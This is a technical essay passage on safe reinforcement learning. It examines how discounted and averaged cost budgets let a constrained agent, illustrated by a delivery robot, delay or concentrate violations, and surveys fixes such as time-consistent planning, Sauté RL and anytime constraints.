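A designer might instead limit the long-run average cost per step, which gives no special weight to early steps. Combining this limit with a discounted reward produces an extreme version of the same behaviour. Suppose the robot violates on each of the first $n$ steps and never again. Its long-run average cost is zero, because a finite number of violations averages to zero over infinitely many steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, its extra reward is $100(1 - 0.99^n)$, which is 99.3 for $n = 500$ and 99.996 for $n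 = 1{,}000$. Each additional violation adds slightly more reward, but violating forever would raise the average cost from 0 to 1. If the limit is below 1, no policy gets the full 100, and if the limit is zero, no policy is best.

Krass, Filar and Sinha (1992), in *A Weighted Markov Decision Process*, found that an optimal policy might not exist for a weighted sum of a discounted total and an average, and gave an algorithm for finding nearly optimal ones. Fernández-Gaucherand, Ghosh and Marcus (1994), in *Controlled Markov processes on the infinite planning horizon*, extended this kind of result to more general state spaces. For any tolerance, they found a nearly optimal policy that follows the best policy for the average after some finite time. In a related continuous-time model, Ghosh and Marcus showed that the agent can follow the best policy for the discounted part until a fixed time and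 then switch to the best one for the average.

The robot therefore does its harm early when reward is discounted and cost is averaged, and late when cost is discounted and reward is averaged. In the second case, it can behave well until violating the constraint forever would fit within the discounted budget, and still earn the highest possible average reward.

Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Mixed Criteria*, an undated handbook chapter, suggest using two discount factors instead, with one close to 1 to replace the average. An optimal policy then exists in any finite model. They also note that problems with several discount factors cannot, in general, be interpreted in terms of several time scales. This weakens the random-lifetime defence of discounting, since factors of 0.99 and 0.95 imply different average lifetimes for the same robot. Different factors make sense if something else makes the harm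 and the reward end at different times. The chapter's examples include production costs that fall at different rates and systems with several unreliable components.

### What safe reinforcement learning does in practice

Many current papers avoid the issue by using one discount factor for both reward and cost. Besides *SGPC*, recent examples are *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (2026) and the standard model in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* and *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) are exceptions. The *ProSh* algorithm adjusts the agent's action probabilities to keep expected cost within budget. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that with two discount factors, an optimal policy that depends only on the current state may not exist, and they let their agent's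 choices depend on a running budget as well.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues report that practical implementations often give cost the higher discount factor, because meeting the constraint takes priority. They use 0.99 for reward and 0.995 for cost in all six of their test environments. They also set the cost factor to 0.995 for two competing methods, which they ran in OmniSafe, an open-source library. Their experiments compare whole algorithms, so they don't show the effect of this choice alone. Contrary to common practice, the robot example gives cost the lower factor, with 0.99 for reward and 0.95 for cost.

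The small gap between 0.99 and 0.995 compounds, so by the end of a 1,000-step episode the penalty for a violation has grown about 150-fold relative to its benefit. This increase is more than enough to remove the incentive to wait in the earlier example of streets that fill up during the day, where a late shortcut earned twice as much as an early one.

Even with a higher cost discount factor, the budget can still allow many violations late in an episode. With a factor of 0.995 and a budget of 10, the robot can commit up to 427 violations at the end of a 1,000-step episode, although it no longer gains by delaying them.

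A higher cost discount factor $\gamma_c$ also loosens the guarantee. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that expected discounted cost exceeds the budget by at most $2\Delta/(1-\gamma_c)$, where $\Delta$ is the largest error in the learned cost predictions. Raising $\gamma_c$ from 0.99 to 0.995 doubles this bound if the error stays the same.

Common training code probably wouldn't reproduce the switch at step 56. To judge an action, it typically estimates the reward and cost that follow, discounts both from the current step, and gives every step in the batch equal weight. A violation at step 56 then brings a reward of 1 and a penalty of 10, as it does at step 0. The choice of $\gamma_c$ still matters when harm comes well after the action that causes it. In the earlier example of a shortcut whose harm comes 69 steps later, the cost of 4 counts as 0.12 with a factor of 0.95, 2 with 0.99,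 and 2.8 with 0.995. Because the discount restarts at every step, the agent may also stop following the plan that was best at step 0, even when reward and cost share a single discount factor.

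## Why a plan that meets its budget at the start can fail the same test later

Suppose the delivery robot makes the best plan it can at step 0, follows it for a while, then solves the same problem again from its current position with the same budget. If the old plan is no longer the best one, or no longer fits the budget, the plan is time-inconsistent. In *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems*, Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010) describe consistency as not having to question, later on, a strategy that was optimal at the first step.

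### Bellman's principle and a fixed threshold

Discounted problems without a budget meet this requirement. Bellman's principle of optimality states that a policy that is optimal from the starting state is also optimal from every state it can reach. As an equation,

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \left\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s')\right] \right\}$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the highest expected discounted reward from state $s$, and $s'$ is the next state. The principle holds because of how the weights $\gamma^t$ factor. The total from step 0 equals the reward collected before step $t$, plus $\gamma^t$ times the discounted total from step $t$ onwards. At step $t$ the first part is in the past and $\gamma^t$ is a positive constant, so the continuation that is best from step $t$ is also best for the whole.

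Other ways of discounting lack this property. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of an agent that weights a reward $t$ steps away by $1/(1+t)$. The agent can buy a gym membership, for a reward of $-1$, then exercise, for $-16$, and then enjoy the benefits, for $30$. Before buying, the whole sequence is worth $-1 - 8 + 10 = 1$, so the agent buys the membership. After buying, the remaining steps are worth $-16 + 15 = -1$, so it goes home instead of exercising.

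A budget causes a similar reversal even with ordinary discounting. Costs factor in the same way as rewards:

$$\sum_{k<t} \gamma^k c_k + \gamma^t C_t \le d$$

Here $C_t$ is the cost-to-go, the discounted cost from step $t$ onwards. Multiplying two totals by the same positive constant doesn't change which is larger, but it can change whether a total falls below a fixed number. Restarting the problem at step $t$ with the condition $C_t \le d$ leaves out the earlier costs and the factor $\gamma^t$. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024) note in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* that because Bellman's principle fails for CMDPs, algorithms can't directly apply the usual method of working backwards from the last step.

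### Solving again with a fresh budget

Suppose the robot runs forever and again violates the constraint only late in the run, this time on every step from 368 onwards. With a discount factor of 0.99, the plan's discounted cost counted from step 0 is $100 \times 0.99^{368} \approx 2.48$, which is within the budget of 2.5. Counted from step 368, it is 100, forty times the budget, even though the robot has followed its plan exactly and nothing unexpected has happened.

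Solving the problem again at every step with a fresh budget can be worse. At step 0, the robot might plan to violate now and at step 1, then comply forever, at a discounted cost of 1.99. It carries out the first step and solves again. The same plan is still within budget, so the robot ends up violating at every step. Its discounted cost is 100, although none of its plans cost more than 1.99.

Whether the robot behaves this way depends on the two discount factors. With factors of 0.95 for reward and 0.99 for cost, it prefers to use up its budget at once, so if it keeps re-solving the problem, it commits a violation at every step. With the factors swapped, it prefers to wait, so it keeps postponing its violations and never commits them.

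A fresh budget can therefore make the robot either reckless or needlessly careful. The reckless case matters more in practice because, according to Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, implementations often give cost a higher discount factor than reward.

### Haviv's example

Chance can produce the same inconsistency without any discounting. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996) shows this with an example that *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) analyses in detail. The example uses long-run averages and requires that the expected fraction of time spent in "bad" states not exceed 0.125.

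The process starts in state $x$ and moves with equal probability to one of two places. The first is a group of states that it never leaves, where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. The second is a state $y$, the only state where there is a decision to make. Action $a$ leads to a group of states that earns 10 per step and keeps the overall frequency of bad states within the limit. Action $b$ leads to a group that earns 20 per step and spends 10% of its time in bad states.

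From $x$, choosing $b$ gives an expected frequency of

$$0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.15$$

which is over the limit, so the optimal plan chooses $a$. But if the problem starts at $y$, action $b$ has a frequency of only 0.1, which is within the limit, and it earns twice as much. The plan that was best at $x$ is no longer best at $y$. Unlike the robot's late violations, though, it hasn't become inadmissible. It has become more cautious than the limit requires.

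The difference arises because the other branch uses up $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$ of the limit, leaving 0.025 for the branch to $y$, which has probability 0.5. The residual limit at $y$ is therefore $0.025/0.5 = 0.05$, and $b$ exceeds it.

Chong and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Suppose the original limit is $\ell$, the optimal policy reaches $y$ at a given time with probability $p$, and the average frequency of bad states after all the other outcomes is $f$. In these terms, their result is that the policy remains optimal from $y$ for a problem with the adjusted limit

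$$\ell_y = \frac{\ell - (1-p)f}{p}$$

Bellman's principle therefore survives in a modified form, in which the policy stays optimal but the problem changes.

The theorem's stated conditions are stricter than necessary. They require a non-negative weight on slack (the limit minus the cost) that makes the average of reward plus weighted slack the same in every group of states where the policy might end up. Haviv's own example doesn't meet them. The average would have to equal the overall expected reward of 5, but the first group has zero reward and exceeds the limit, so its average can't be above zero.

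The same conclusion follows from a simpler argument. Suppose some continuation from $y$ met the limit of 0.05 and earned more reward than the original one. Inserting it into the plan would raise the reward from $x$ without breaking the original limit, so the plan couldn't have been optimal. This argument works whenever the policy may depend on the time and what has happened so far.

### Squander or save

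The adjusted limit can also be looser than the original. In another example from Chong and colleagues, a person wins the lottery with a small probability $\varepsilon$. Winners can squander the money or save it, and losers can buy a yacht or not. The limit on the expected fraction of time spent broke is 0.3. Losers are broke 40% of the time if they buy the yacht and 20% if they don't, so the best plan tells them not to buy. The adjusted limit for winners is

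$$\frac{0.3 - (1-\varepsilon) \times 0.2}{\varepsilon} = 0.2 + \frac{0.1}{\varepsilon}$$

With a 1% chance of winning, this limit is 10.2, or 1,020%. A winner can't be broke more than 100% of the time, so the limit never restricts them. Squandering is no safer for a winner, and the constraint allows it only because winning is so unlikely.

*A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) gives a version with a finite total instead of a long-run average. The chance of winning is 0.1, and the probability of bankruptcy must not exceed 0.3.

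| Outcome and choice | Enjoyment | Probability of bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Win and squander | 50 | 1 |
| Win and save | 30 | 0.05 |
| Lose and squander | 20 | 0.4 |
| Lose and save | 10 | 0.2 |

The limit on the probability of bankruptcy is 0.3. Always saving gives an expected enjoyment of 12 and a bankruptcy probability of 0.185. Squandering only after a win raises these to 14 and 0.28, so it is the best plan that doesn't randomise. But if a winner solves the problem again with the same limit, squandering is no longer allowed.

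Chow and Pavone describe time-inconsistent behaviour as irrational and propose dividing the risk limit between the branches in advance. They mistakenly report that the resulting plan is always to save. Their rule allows a limit of 1 on the winning branch and 0.2 on the losing branch, since $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.28$, so the correct plan is again to squander after a win. Dividing the limit makes the plan consistent, but it doesn't make the winner more careful.

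### What carries over to discounted budgets

The same reasoning applies to a discounted total. Let $B$ be the expected discounted cost before step $t$, and $\bar{C}$ the average cost-to-go in the other states that the agent might be in at step $t$. The original budget $d$ then limits the cost-to-go from $y$ to

$$\frac{1}{p}\left[\frac{d - B}{\gamma^t} - (1-p)\,\bar{C}\right]$$

The new element is the division by $\gamma^t$. Nothing in the robot's late-violation plan is random, and no cost comes before step 368, so the limit at that step is $2.5/0.99^{368}$, or about 101, which is high enough to allow a violation at every step from then on.

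Low probability can have the same effect at the first step. Suppose a street festival fills the robot's route on one day in 100, and the robot learns this at step 0. If its discounted cost is 1.5 on ordinary days, its limit on festival days is $(2.5 - 0.99 \times 1.5)/0.01 = 101.5$. The budget therefore allows it to crowd pedestrians at every step on the busiest days. An undiscounted budget doesn't prevent this. With a limit of 25 violations in 1,000 steps, the robot could commit 15 on ordinary days and 1,000 on festival days, for an average of 24.85.

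In a discounted budget, delaying a violation reduces its weight just as making it less likely does. A violation certain to happen at step 458 has about the same weight, 0.01, as one with a 1% chance of happening at step 0. The two cases are equivalent under the random-lifetime reading, but a robot that always completes its episode would commit the first violation in every episode and the second in only 1% of them.

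### Keeping to the original plan

One response is to accept the inconsistency and have the agent keep following its original plan. That plan meets the constraint, which limits an average calculated from the start. Chong and colleagues point out that Bellman's principle requires the remaining decisions to be optimal, but ask why they must be optimal for the same problem. *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara, 2022) shows that consistency can be restored if decisions can depend on the current level of the constraint as well as the usual state.

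This position doesn't rule out replanning. Yan, Goulart and Cannon (2018), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints*, study a controller that solves a new optimisation problem at every step, under a limit on the discounted sum of violation probabilities. Each new limit comes from the remainder of the previous plan, adjusted for the latest disturbance. The limit may rise or fall, but they prove that the controller's actual behaviour satisfies the original constraint. So the trouble comes from renewing the budget at each step, and an agent that doesn't do this can safely keep replanning. But the guarantee still concerns a discounted sum, and the constraint is designed to ignore violations in the far future.

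Researchers who train risk-averse agents face a similar choice. They can fix a measure of risk at the start or assess risk afresh at each step. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, train agents to optimise a fixed measure, then calculate which measure the policy is in effect optimising at later steps. This shows how the agents' attitude to risk changes over time. They note that the measures that result from assessing risk afresh at each step are hard to interpret.

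The main objection is that the plan may depend on events that can no longer happen. In Haviv's example, an agent at $y$ gives up half its possible reward because of a branch it has already avoided.

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a rover that must take one of two tunnels in a cave, where rocks would damage its wheels. Tunnel A offers more reward, and its expected cost is 8 if a noisy sensor indicates rocks and 2 if it doesn't. The two readings are equally likely, so always taking tunnel A has an expected cost of 5, exactly the budget. The optimal plan therefore takes tunnel A even after the sensor indicates rocks, when the expected cost is 8 and the other tunnel is safer. The paper calls this "stochastic self-destruction".

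### Holding every run to the limit

Haviv preferred to require that the limit hold with probability 1, not just in expectation. This is a sample-path constraint, which Ross and Varadarajan had already studied for long-run averages in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* (1989). They found that it is equivalent to the constraint in expectation for some classes of problem, but the two lead to different policies in many others.

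A sample-path constraint resolves "squander or save" because a lottery winner who squanders the money breaks the limit in that run, however unlikely the run was. The constraint can still let winners do more than losers. In a variant from Chong and colleagues, only a winner can afford the yacht without exceeding the limit, so only the winner buys it.

But a limit on every run may be impossible to meet. In Haviv's example, half of all runs enter the group with a frequency of 0.2 whatever the agent does, so no policy satisfies a limit of 0.125. Ross and Varadarajan's *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* (1991) proves that a simple, nearly optimal policy exists if some policy meets the constraint.

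The delivery robot could easily face the same problem. Three unavoidable violations at the start of a run have a discounted cost of 2.97, so if there is any chance that pedestrians will crowd the robot on its first three steps, no policy can guarantee a total of 2.5 or less.

Ho and colleagues propose a compromise in which, at every point in a run, the expected total cost given what the agent has observed so far must stay within the original budget. The rover can still go over budget through bad luck, but it can't choose a tunnel that it expects to put it over. They tested this on six small problems, counting a run as a violation if the cost incurred so far, as estimated from the agent's observations, exceeded the budget. An existing algorithm that planned only once broke the budget in 36% to 75% of runs, depending on the problem, while their algorithm never did. With their algorithm, the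 reward fell only from 11.98 to 11.77 on one rock-collecting task, but from 10.78 to 6.61 on a larger one.

Neither approach would stop the robot that starts violating at step 368. Every run of that plan has a discounted cost of 2.48, so the plan satisfies a sample-path limit of 2.5. It also satisfies the condition from Ho and colleagues at every step, because that condition still discounts later costs back to the start. Both constraints remove the extra freedom to violate in unlikely branches, but not at late steps.

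### Limiting only what a decision can change

Chong and colleagues suggest a different fix. The decision at $y$ has no effect on the branch the process has already avoided, so they put no limit on the states in that branch and a separate limit on each of the two groups of states the decision can lead to. The agent can then choose $b$ both when it plans from $x$ and when it arrives at $y$.

The plan is now consistent, but the overall frequency of bad states is 0.15. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the designer meant by the 0.125 limit. If it was a standard for the agent's decisions, it is fair to leave out unavoidable harm. If it was the most harm that people nearby could tolerate, the agent should compensate for the unavoidable harm by being more careful elsewhere.

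Deciding which violations are unavoidable can also be difficult. Once the robot has entered a packed street, it may be unable to avoid crowding people, but it could have taken another street. If the designer exempts all violations that the current decision can't prevent, the robot gains by entering places where it can't avoid them. The limit therefore has to cover the earlier decision to enter the street, including all its later consequences.

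### Treating later selves as players

The remaining approach takes into account from the start that the agent will plan again. *Here, there and everywhere* (Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo, 2026) traces the idea to the economist Robert Strotz, who treated a person at different times as different players in a game. The paper distinguishes three kinds of agent. A pre-committed agent keeps to its first plan. A naive agent keeps making new plans and expects to follow each one. A sophisticated agent looks for an equilibrium, a plan that no later self would want to change, given how the selves after it will behave.

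In the gym example, the pre-committed agent buys the membership and exercises, which is worth 1 when judged from the start. The naive agent buys the membership but then goes home, which is worth $-1$. The sophisticated agent foresees that it would go home, so it never buys the membership and gets 0.

The results from Ho and colleagues show the same ordering with a cost budget. In a simplified version of the rover problem, the algorithm that planned once earned a reward of 12.00 but broke the budget in 51% of runs. When it replanned at each step with the remaining budget, it stayed within the budget in every run, but its reward fell to 6.12. A sophisticated agent would choose the cautious route from the start and earn 10.

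Planning again didn't always make the agent safe, though. The violation rate fell in five of the six problems but stayed above zero in four of those, and in the sixth it rose from 51% to 78%. So even an agent that accounts for past costs can start on a route that its later plans can't make safe.

Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo study objectives that change with the current state, not cost budgets, but the idea can be applied to the delivery robot. Suppose the self at each step has a fresh budget of 2.5 and gains equally from any violation. If all later selves violate with probability 2.5%, their cost-to-go is 2.5, which counts as 2.475 one step earlier. That leaves the current self 0.025, so it too can violate with probability at most 2.5%. This is an equilibrium, and it produces the rate the designer intended, an average of 25 violations per 1,000 steps. If each self ignored the later selves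 instead of allowing for them, the fresh budgets would lead to constant violations.

Other problems may have no equilibrium. In Haviv's example, the self at $y$ has a fresh limit of 0.125 and chooses $b$. The expected frequency from $x$ is then 0.15, and the self at $x$ has no decision that could lower it.

### Is the inconsistency a safety fault?

A time-inconsistent plan isn't necessarily unsafe. In Haviv's example, the agent loses reward by keeping to its plan, but the expected frequency stays within the designer's limit of 0.125. Switching to $b$ at $y$ would raise it to 0.15.

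The festival plan is harder to judge. With an undiscounted budget, it averages fewer than 25 violations per day, which meets the purpose of the running example. An insurer covering a large fleet might care only about that average. People at the festival would reasonably object that the robot's good behaviour on other days doesn't protect them. If the designer agrees, the constraint must limit harm on each kind of day, or in each run where that is possible. Making the plan time-consistent wouldn't necessarily answer the objection, which is about how harm is distributed across different days.

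The late-violation plan also fails on average, because it commits 632 violations in every 1,000-step episode. Its cost-to-go at step 368 is 100, which includes harm that was almost entirely discounted in the total at step 0. The inconsistency is a useful warning here, although it comes from the discounting and not from the possibility that the agent might change its mind. An agent that never reconsidered would still commit all 632 violations.

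When a plan passes at the start and fails later, a designer can repeat both checks with undiscounted costs. If the plan now exceeds the budget at the start, discounting was hiding real harm. If it still passes at the start and fails only in some later situations, the budget limits only the average cost across chance outcomes, and the designer has to decide whether that is acceptable. Neither check covers an agent that renews its budget whenever it plans, because each plan can pass while the agent's total cost exceeds the budget. The designer then has to add up the costs the agent actually incurs.

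## Carrying the remaining budget in the state

An agent that resets its budget whenever it plans does not track what it has already spent. The main fix is to add the remaining budget to the agent's observations, so that each decision depends on both the state of the world and the budget left.

### The update rule

Let $z_t$ be the remaining budget at step $t$. To find it, subtract the discounted costs so far from the original budget $d$, then divide by $\gamma^t$ to express the result in the units of step $t$:

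$$z_t = \frac{d - \sum_{k<t} \gamma^k c_k}{\gamma^t}$$

The whole run stays within budget if the cost-to-go from step $t$ is at most $z_t$. One step later, the numerator has fallen by $\gamma^t c_t$ and the denominator has gained a factor of $\gamma$, so

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}, \qquad z_0 = d$$

*SAUTE RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) derives this rule and builds a learning method on it. The update uses only the current budget and cost, so the agent doesn't need to remember its history or the step number. The pair $(s, z)$ has the Markov property, so Bellman's principle applies and the agent's plans stay time-consistent.

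The rule also turns the limit on the total cost into a limit on the cost of each step. In their survey, Wachi and colleagues prove a lemma that the discounted total stays within $d$ exactly when $c_t \le z_t at every step. (The sum in the printed lemma stops one step too early, but the proof uses the correct sum.) The lemma requires that costs are never negative, so that a total that has gone over the limit can't come back down.

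The delivery robot that solved its problem again with a fresh budget of 2.5 violated the constraint at every step. If it tracks its remaining budget instead, the first violation leaves it with $(2.5 - 1)/0.99 = 1.52$ and the second with 0.52, which is too little for a third straight away.

### Unspent budget grows

But the robot can commit a third violation and stay within its budget if it waits. Dividing by $\gamma$ at every step makes the remaining budget grow. At a discount factor of 0.99, it grows by about 1% per step, so the 0.52 reaches 1 after 65 steps.

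If the robot incurs no cost, its remaining budget doubles every 69 steps. It grows from 2.5 to 380 by step 500 and to about 57,000 by step 999, when the only step left can incur a cost of at most 1.

The budget also stops constraining the robot once it exceeds 100. If the robot violates at every step, its budget stays constant only when $z = (z-1)/0.99$, which gives $z = 100$. A smaller budget eventually runs out under constant violation, while a larger one keeps growing because dividing by 0.99 adds more than each violation subtracts. In the late-violation plan from the previous section, the budget passes 100 by step 368.

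Tracking the remaining budget makes that plan time-consistent but doesn't prevent it, because the agent then correctly applies a discounted constraint, which gives less weight to later harm.

If the cost discount factor is 1, the remaining budget no longer grows between steps. It equals the original limit minus the sum of costs so far, so a limit of 25 allows 25 violations whenever they happen. Removing the discount is easier here than in most methods because the usual reasons to discount cost come from having to predict it, and this agent uses a running total of past costs instead. The agent still has to predict reward, but discounting reward is enough to make the Bellman update a contraction.

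Sootla and colleagues define their problem with a cost discount factor below 1 but set it to 1 in all their experiments. They also divide the remaining budget by the original budget and say the ratio always lies between 0 and 1. That holds without discounting, as long as the agent hasn't overspent. With a discount factor of 0.99, the ratio could reach 152 by step 500.

### Sauté RL

Sauté RL also changes the reward, because tracking the budget doesn't by itself discourage the agent from exceeding it. While $z_t \ge 0$, the agent receives its normal reward. Once $z_t$ is negative, it receives a penalty of $-n$ on every step instead. Any standard learning algorithm can then train the agent on the modified task, with no Lagrange multiplier and no separate prediction of cost.

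With an infinite penalty, any policy with a finite expected score must stay within budget with probability 1. The method therefore replaces a limit on average cost with a limit on every run. In practice, training needs a finite penalty $n$. Sootla and colleagues prove that the best achievable score approaches that of the infinite-penalty problem as $n$ grows, but they note that the best policies need not converge in the same way.

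The experiments with Sauté agents used simulated pendulums, a robot arm and two Safety Gym robots. Each agent was trained with five random seeds and evaluated on 100 runs. On a task where the agent must swing a pendulum upright, every Sauté run stayed within the budget of 30. Agents trained with a Lagrange multiplier, or with the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, sometimes exceeded it. In Safety Gym, a few Sauté runs also went over the limit, but the competing agents did so regularly. The competing agents earned more reward on average.

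The paper describes the pendulum agents as safe "with probability one", but 100 violation-free runs of a policy are also compatible with a violation rate of up to about 3%. The comparison is still informative because the competing agents violated the constraint in the same tests.

In a task with a double pendulum, the competing agents met the limit on average by incurring high costs from some starting positions and low costs from others. This is the festival plan from the previous section, but here trained agents learned it. The Sauté agent had to meet the same limit from every starting position.

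On the same task, the agent also needed to see its remaining budget. When Sootla and colleagues hid it but kept the penalty, the agent became overcautious and left much of the budget unused. Hiding the budget did little harm on the single pendulum, because the test runs all started from nearly the same position and used up the budget in similar ways.

One policy can also serve several budgets, because the budget is the starting value of $z$. Agents trained with a budget of 60 performed about as well at 40 and 80 as agents trained for those budgets, although a few runs exceeded the limit. Training with random budgets between 5 and 100 produced safer agents than training only at 60.

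### After the budget runs out

Sauté RL gives the agent no reason to avoid further violations once it has exceeded its budget. Costs are never negative, so a negative budget can't recover, and the agent receives $-n$ on every remaining step whatever it does. A delivery robot that has just committed its 26th violation gains nothing by avoiding a 27th. If crowds make the 26th unavoidable, the robot might then be more dangerous than one with an ordinary penalty for each violation.

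The formula checks the budget before each step, so overspending later in an episode brings fewer penalties. In a 1,000-step episode, overspending at step 500 brings 499 penalties, while overspending at step 990 brings nine. A large $n$ makes up for most of this difference but can't deter overspending on the last step, which brings no penalty.

The designer can't make $n$ very large, either. On the double pendulum, where the normal cost per step was between 0 and 1, raising $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs over the limit. Raising it to 10,000 or 100,000 increased that number again, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems.

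*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) uses a penalty that avoids the first two problems. The agent observes its accumulated undiscounted cost, which carries the same information as the remaining budget. On the step when this total first exceeds the limit, the penalty is $\lambda$ times the total so far. After that, the penalty is $\lambda$ times each new cost. The robot therefore receives a penalty of $26\lambda$ for its 26th violation and $\lambda$ for each later one.

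They also divide each penalty by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor for reward. The training objective multiplies the penalty by $\gamma^t$, so the two factors cancel. The total penalty for a run with total cost $D$ is therefore $\lambda D$ if $D$ exceeds the limit and zero otherwise, regardless of when the costs occur.

This makes it possible to calculate how large $\lambda$ must be. Let $\Psi^*$ be the highest expected reward without any constraint, and $\bar\Psi$ the highest for a policy that never exceeds the limit. The second policy pays no penalty, so the best policy under the new objective must score at least $\bar\Psi$. Its reward can't exceed $\Psi^*$, so its expected penalty is at most $\Psi^* - \bar\Psi$. Every run over the limit $d$ pays more than $\lambda d$, which gives

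$$P(D > d) \le \frac{\Psi^* - \bar\Psi}{\lambda d}$$

Suppose the robot could earn 30 more units of reward by ignoring pedestrians than by always staying within 25 violations. A $\lambda$ of 24 would then keep the probability of exceeding the limit to 5% or less.

Jiang and colleagues give another threshold for $\lambda$ that keeps the average cost within the limit. Its denominator is the gap between the limit and the highest average cost that a policy can incur in runs that stay within the limit. In this example, the robot can commit exactly 25 violations in every run, so the gap is zero and no finite $\lambda$ meets the condition.

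Dividing by $\gamma^t$ also makes penalties very large late in an episode. With a reward discount factor of 0.99, a penalty is about 8,500 times larger at step 900 than at step 0. Sauté RL had trouble with large penalties, so this could make long episodes hard to learn from. The agent must also observe the time, because the penalty now depends on it.

### Budgets that bind at every step

Another option is to remove actions that would exceed the remaining budget. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study constraints that require the accumulated cost to stay within the budget $B$ at every step, with probability 1. When costs can't be negative, this is the same as limiting the final total of every run. The two differ when some costs are negative, as when a car refuels, because a run can then exceed the budget midway and still end within it. The anytime constraint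 rules out such runs, since the car would run out of fuel before it could refuel.

A two-step example shows why the agent must know what it has spent. On the first step, the agent incurs a cost of either $B$ or 0 with equal probability, whatever it does. On the second, it can take a reward $x$ at a cost of $B$, or decline. An agent that remembers the first cost takes the reward only when that cost was 0, and earns $x/2$ on average. An agent that doesn't remember must always decline, since otherwise it might spend $2B$ when its budget is $B$, so it earns nothing.

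If the limit applies only to the average, it allows the forgetful agent to take the reward half the time. The agent's expected cost is then exactly $B$, but its total cost reaches $2B$ in a quarter of runs. Making the first cost rarer and larger can make the worst excess over $B$ arbitrarily large without changing the average.

Holding every run to the limit makes the problem much harder to solve in general. McMahan and Zhu prove that it is NP-hard, so an algorithm that solved every case quickly would also quickly solve a large class of problems that have no known fast solution. Their proof encodes the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. At each step the agent accepts or rejects one item, with the item's value as reward and its weight as cost. With two or more budgets, even finding a policy that meets the constraints is NP-hard.

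The difficulty comes from the number of different totals the agent might have to remember, which can double at every step when costs are arbitrary fractions. In tests on knapsack-type problems, finding an exact solution for 15 steps took about a minute.

Rounding makes these problems manageable. McMahan and Zhu round each cost down to a multiple of a small unit, so that many totals become equal. When runs were allowed to exceed the budget by up to 10%, their algorithm solved 100-step problems in about two seconds. To guarantee that no run exceeds the real budget, the designer can give the algorithm a slightly smaller budget. This can lose a lot of reward in theory, but it lost little in their tests.

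The delivery robot doesn't have this problem if its costs are undiscounted. Each cost is 0 or 1 and the limit is 25, so the totals within budget are the whole numbers from 0 to 25, and tracking them makes the set of states 26 times larger. With discounting, almost every pattern of violations would have a different total. Removing the discount therefore makes the calculation easier as well as closing the loophole.

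McMahan and Zhu also extend their approximation to discounted costs on tasks that never end, where late violations can again escape the constraint. They stop planning at the step after which all future discounted costs add up to less than a tolerance $\epsilon$. With a discount factor of 0.99, a maximum cost of 1 per step and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is step 687. The policy exceeds its discounted budget by at most 0.1, however many violations it commits after that step.

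### Budgets that hold only on average

A limit on every run may be impossible to meet, as in Haviv's example. A designer who wants to limit only the average needs a different way to update the remaining budget, because subtracting actual costs leaves unlucky runs with too little.

In 2004, Richard Chen and Gilmer Blankenship derived dynamic programming equations for discounted problems with expected-value constraints. In this approach, the agent chooses both an action and how to divide its remaining allowance among the states that might follow. The shares only have to average out to the right amount.

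Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, use a fixed rule for this division. Their method first learns $Q_C^*(s,a)$, the lowest expected discounted cost that the agent can achieve after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It permits an action only if this number is within the remaining budget $z$. If randomness plays no part, the ordinary update works, and restricting the agent to permitted actions is equivalent to the original constraint. Otherwise they use

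$$z' = V_C^*(s') + \frac{z - Q_C^*(s,a)}{\gamma}$$

where $V_C^*(s')$ is the lowest expected cost from the next state. The agent receives enough budget to cover the unavoidable cost of wherever it ends up, plus its slack, the part of the budget that it didn't need.

Suppose the robot has a budget of 2 and turns a corner at no immediate cost. Half the time it finds an empty street where it can avoid all violations, and half the time a crowded one with an unavoidable expected cost of 4. The lowest expected cost of turning is $0.99 \times 2 = 1.98$, which is within the budget, so the method permits the turn. The ordinary update would leave 2.02 on either street, which is too little for the crowded one. The new rule leaves 0.02 on the empty street and 4.02 on the crowded one, which still averages 2.02.

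Brahmanage and Kumar prove that, under this rule, the agent always has a permitted action and its expected discounted cost stays within the original budget. So the agent never runs out of budget to protect, as it can in Sauté RL. But a robot that repeatedly finds crowded streets keeps receiving more budget, and its total cost for that run can far exceed the limit.

The rule does prevent the worst of the festival plan, because all branches receive the same slack and the robot can't save its whole allowance for a rare event. Suppose the festival comes on one day in 100 and has an unavoidable expected cost of 10, while ordinary days have none. The method's rule for the starting budget gives the robot a budget of 12.4 on festival days and 2.4 on ordinary days. In the previous section, a limit on the overall average allowed 101.5 on festival days.

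Late violations still use up little of the budget, because the slack grows by a factor of $1/\gamma$ at every step. Removing the discount is also harder here than in Sauté RL, because the method depends on a learned prediction of future cost, so the usual reasons for discounting apply again.

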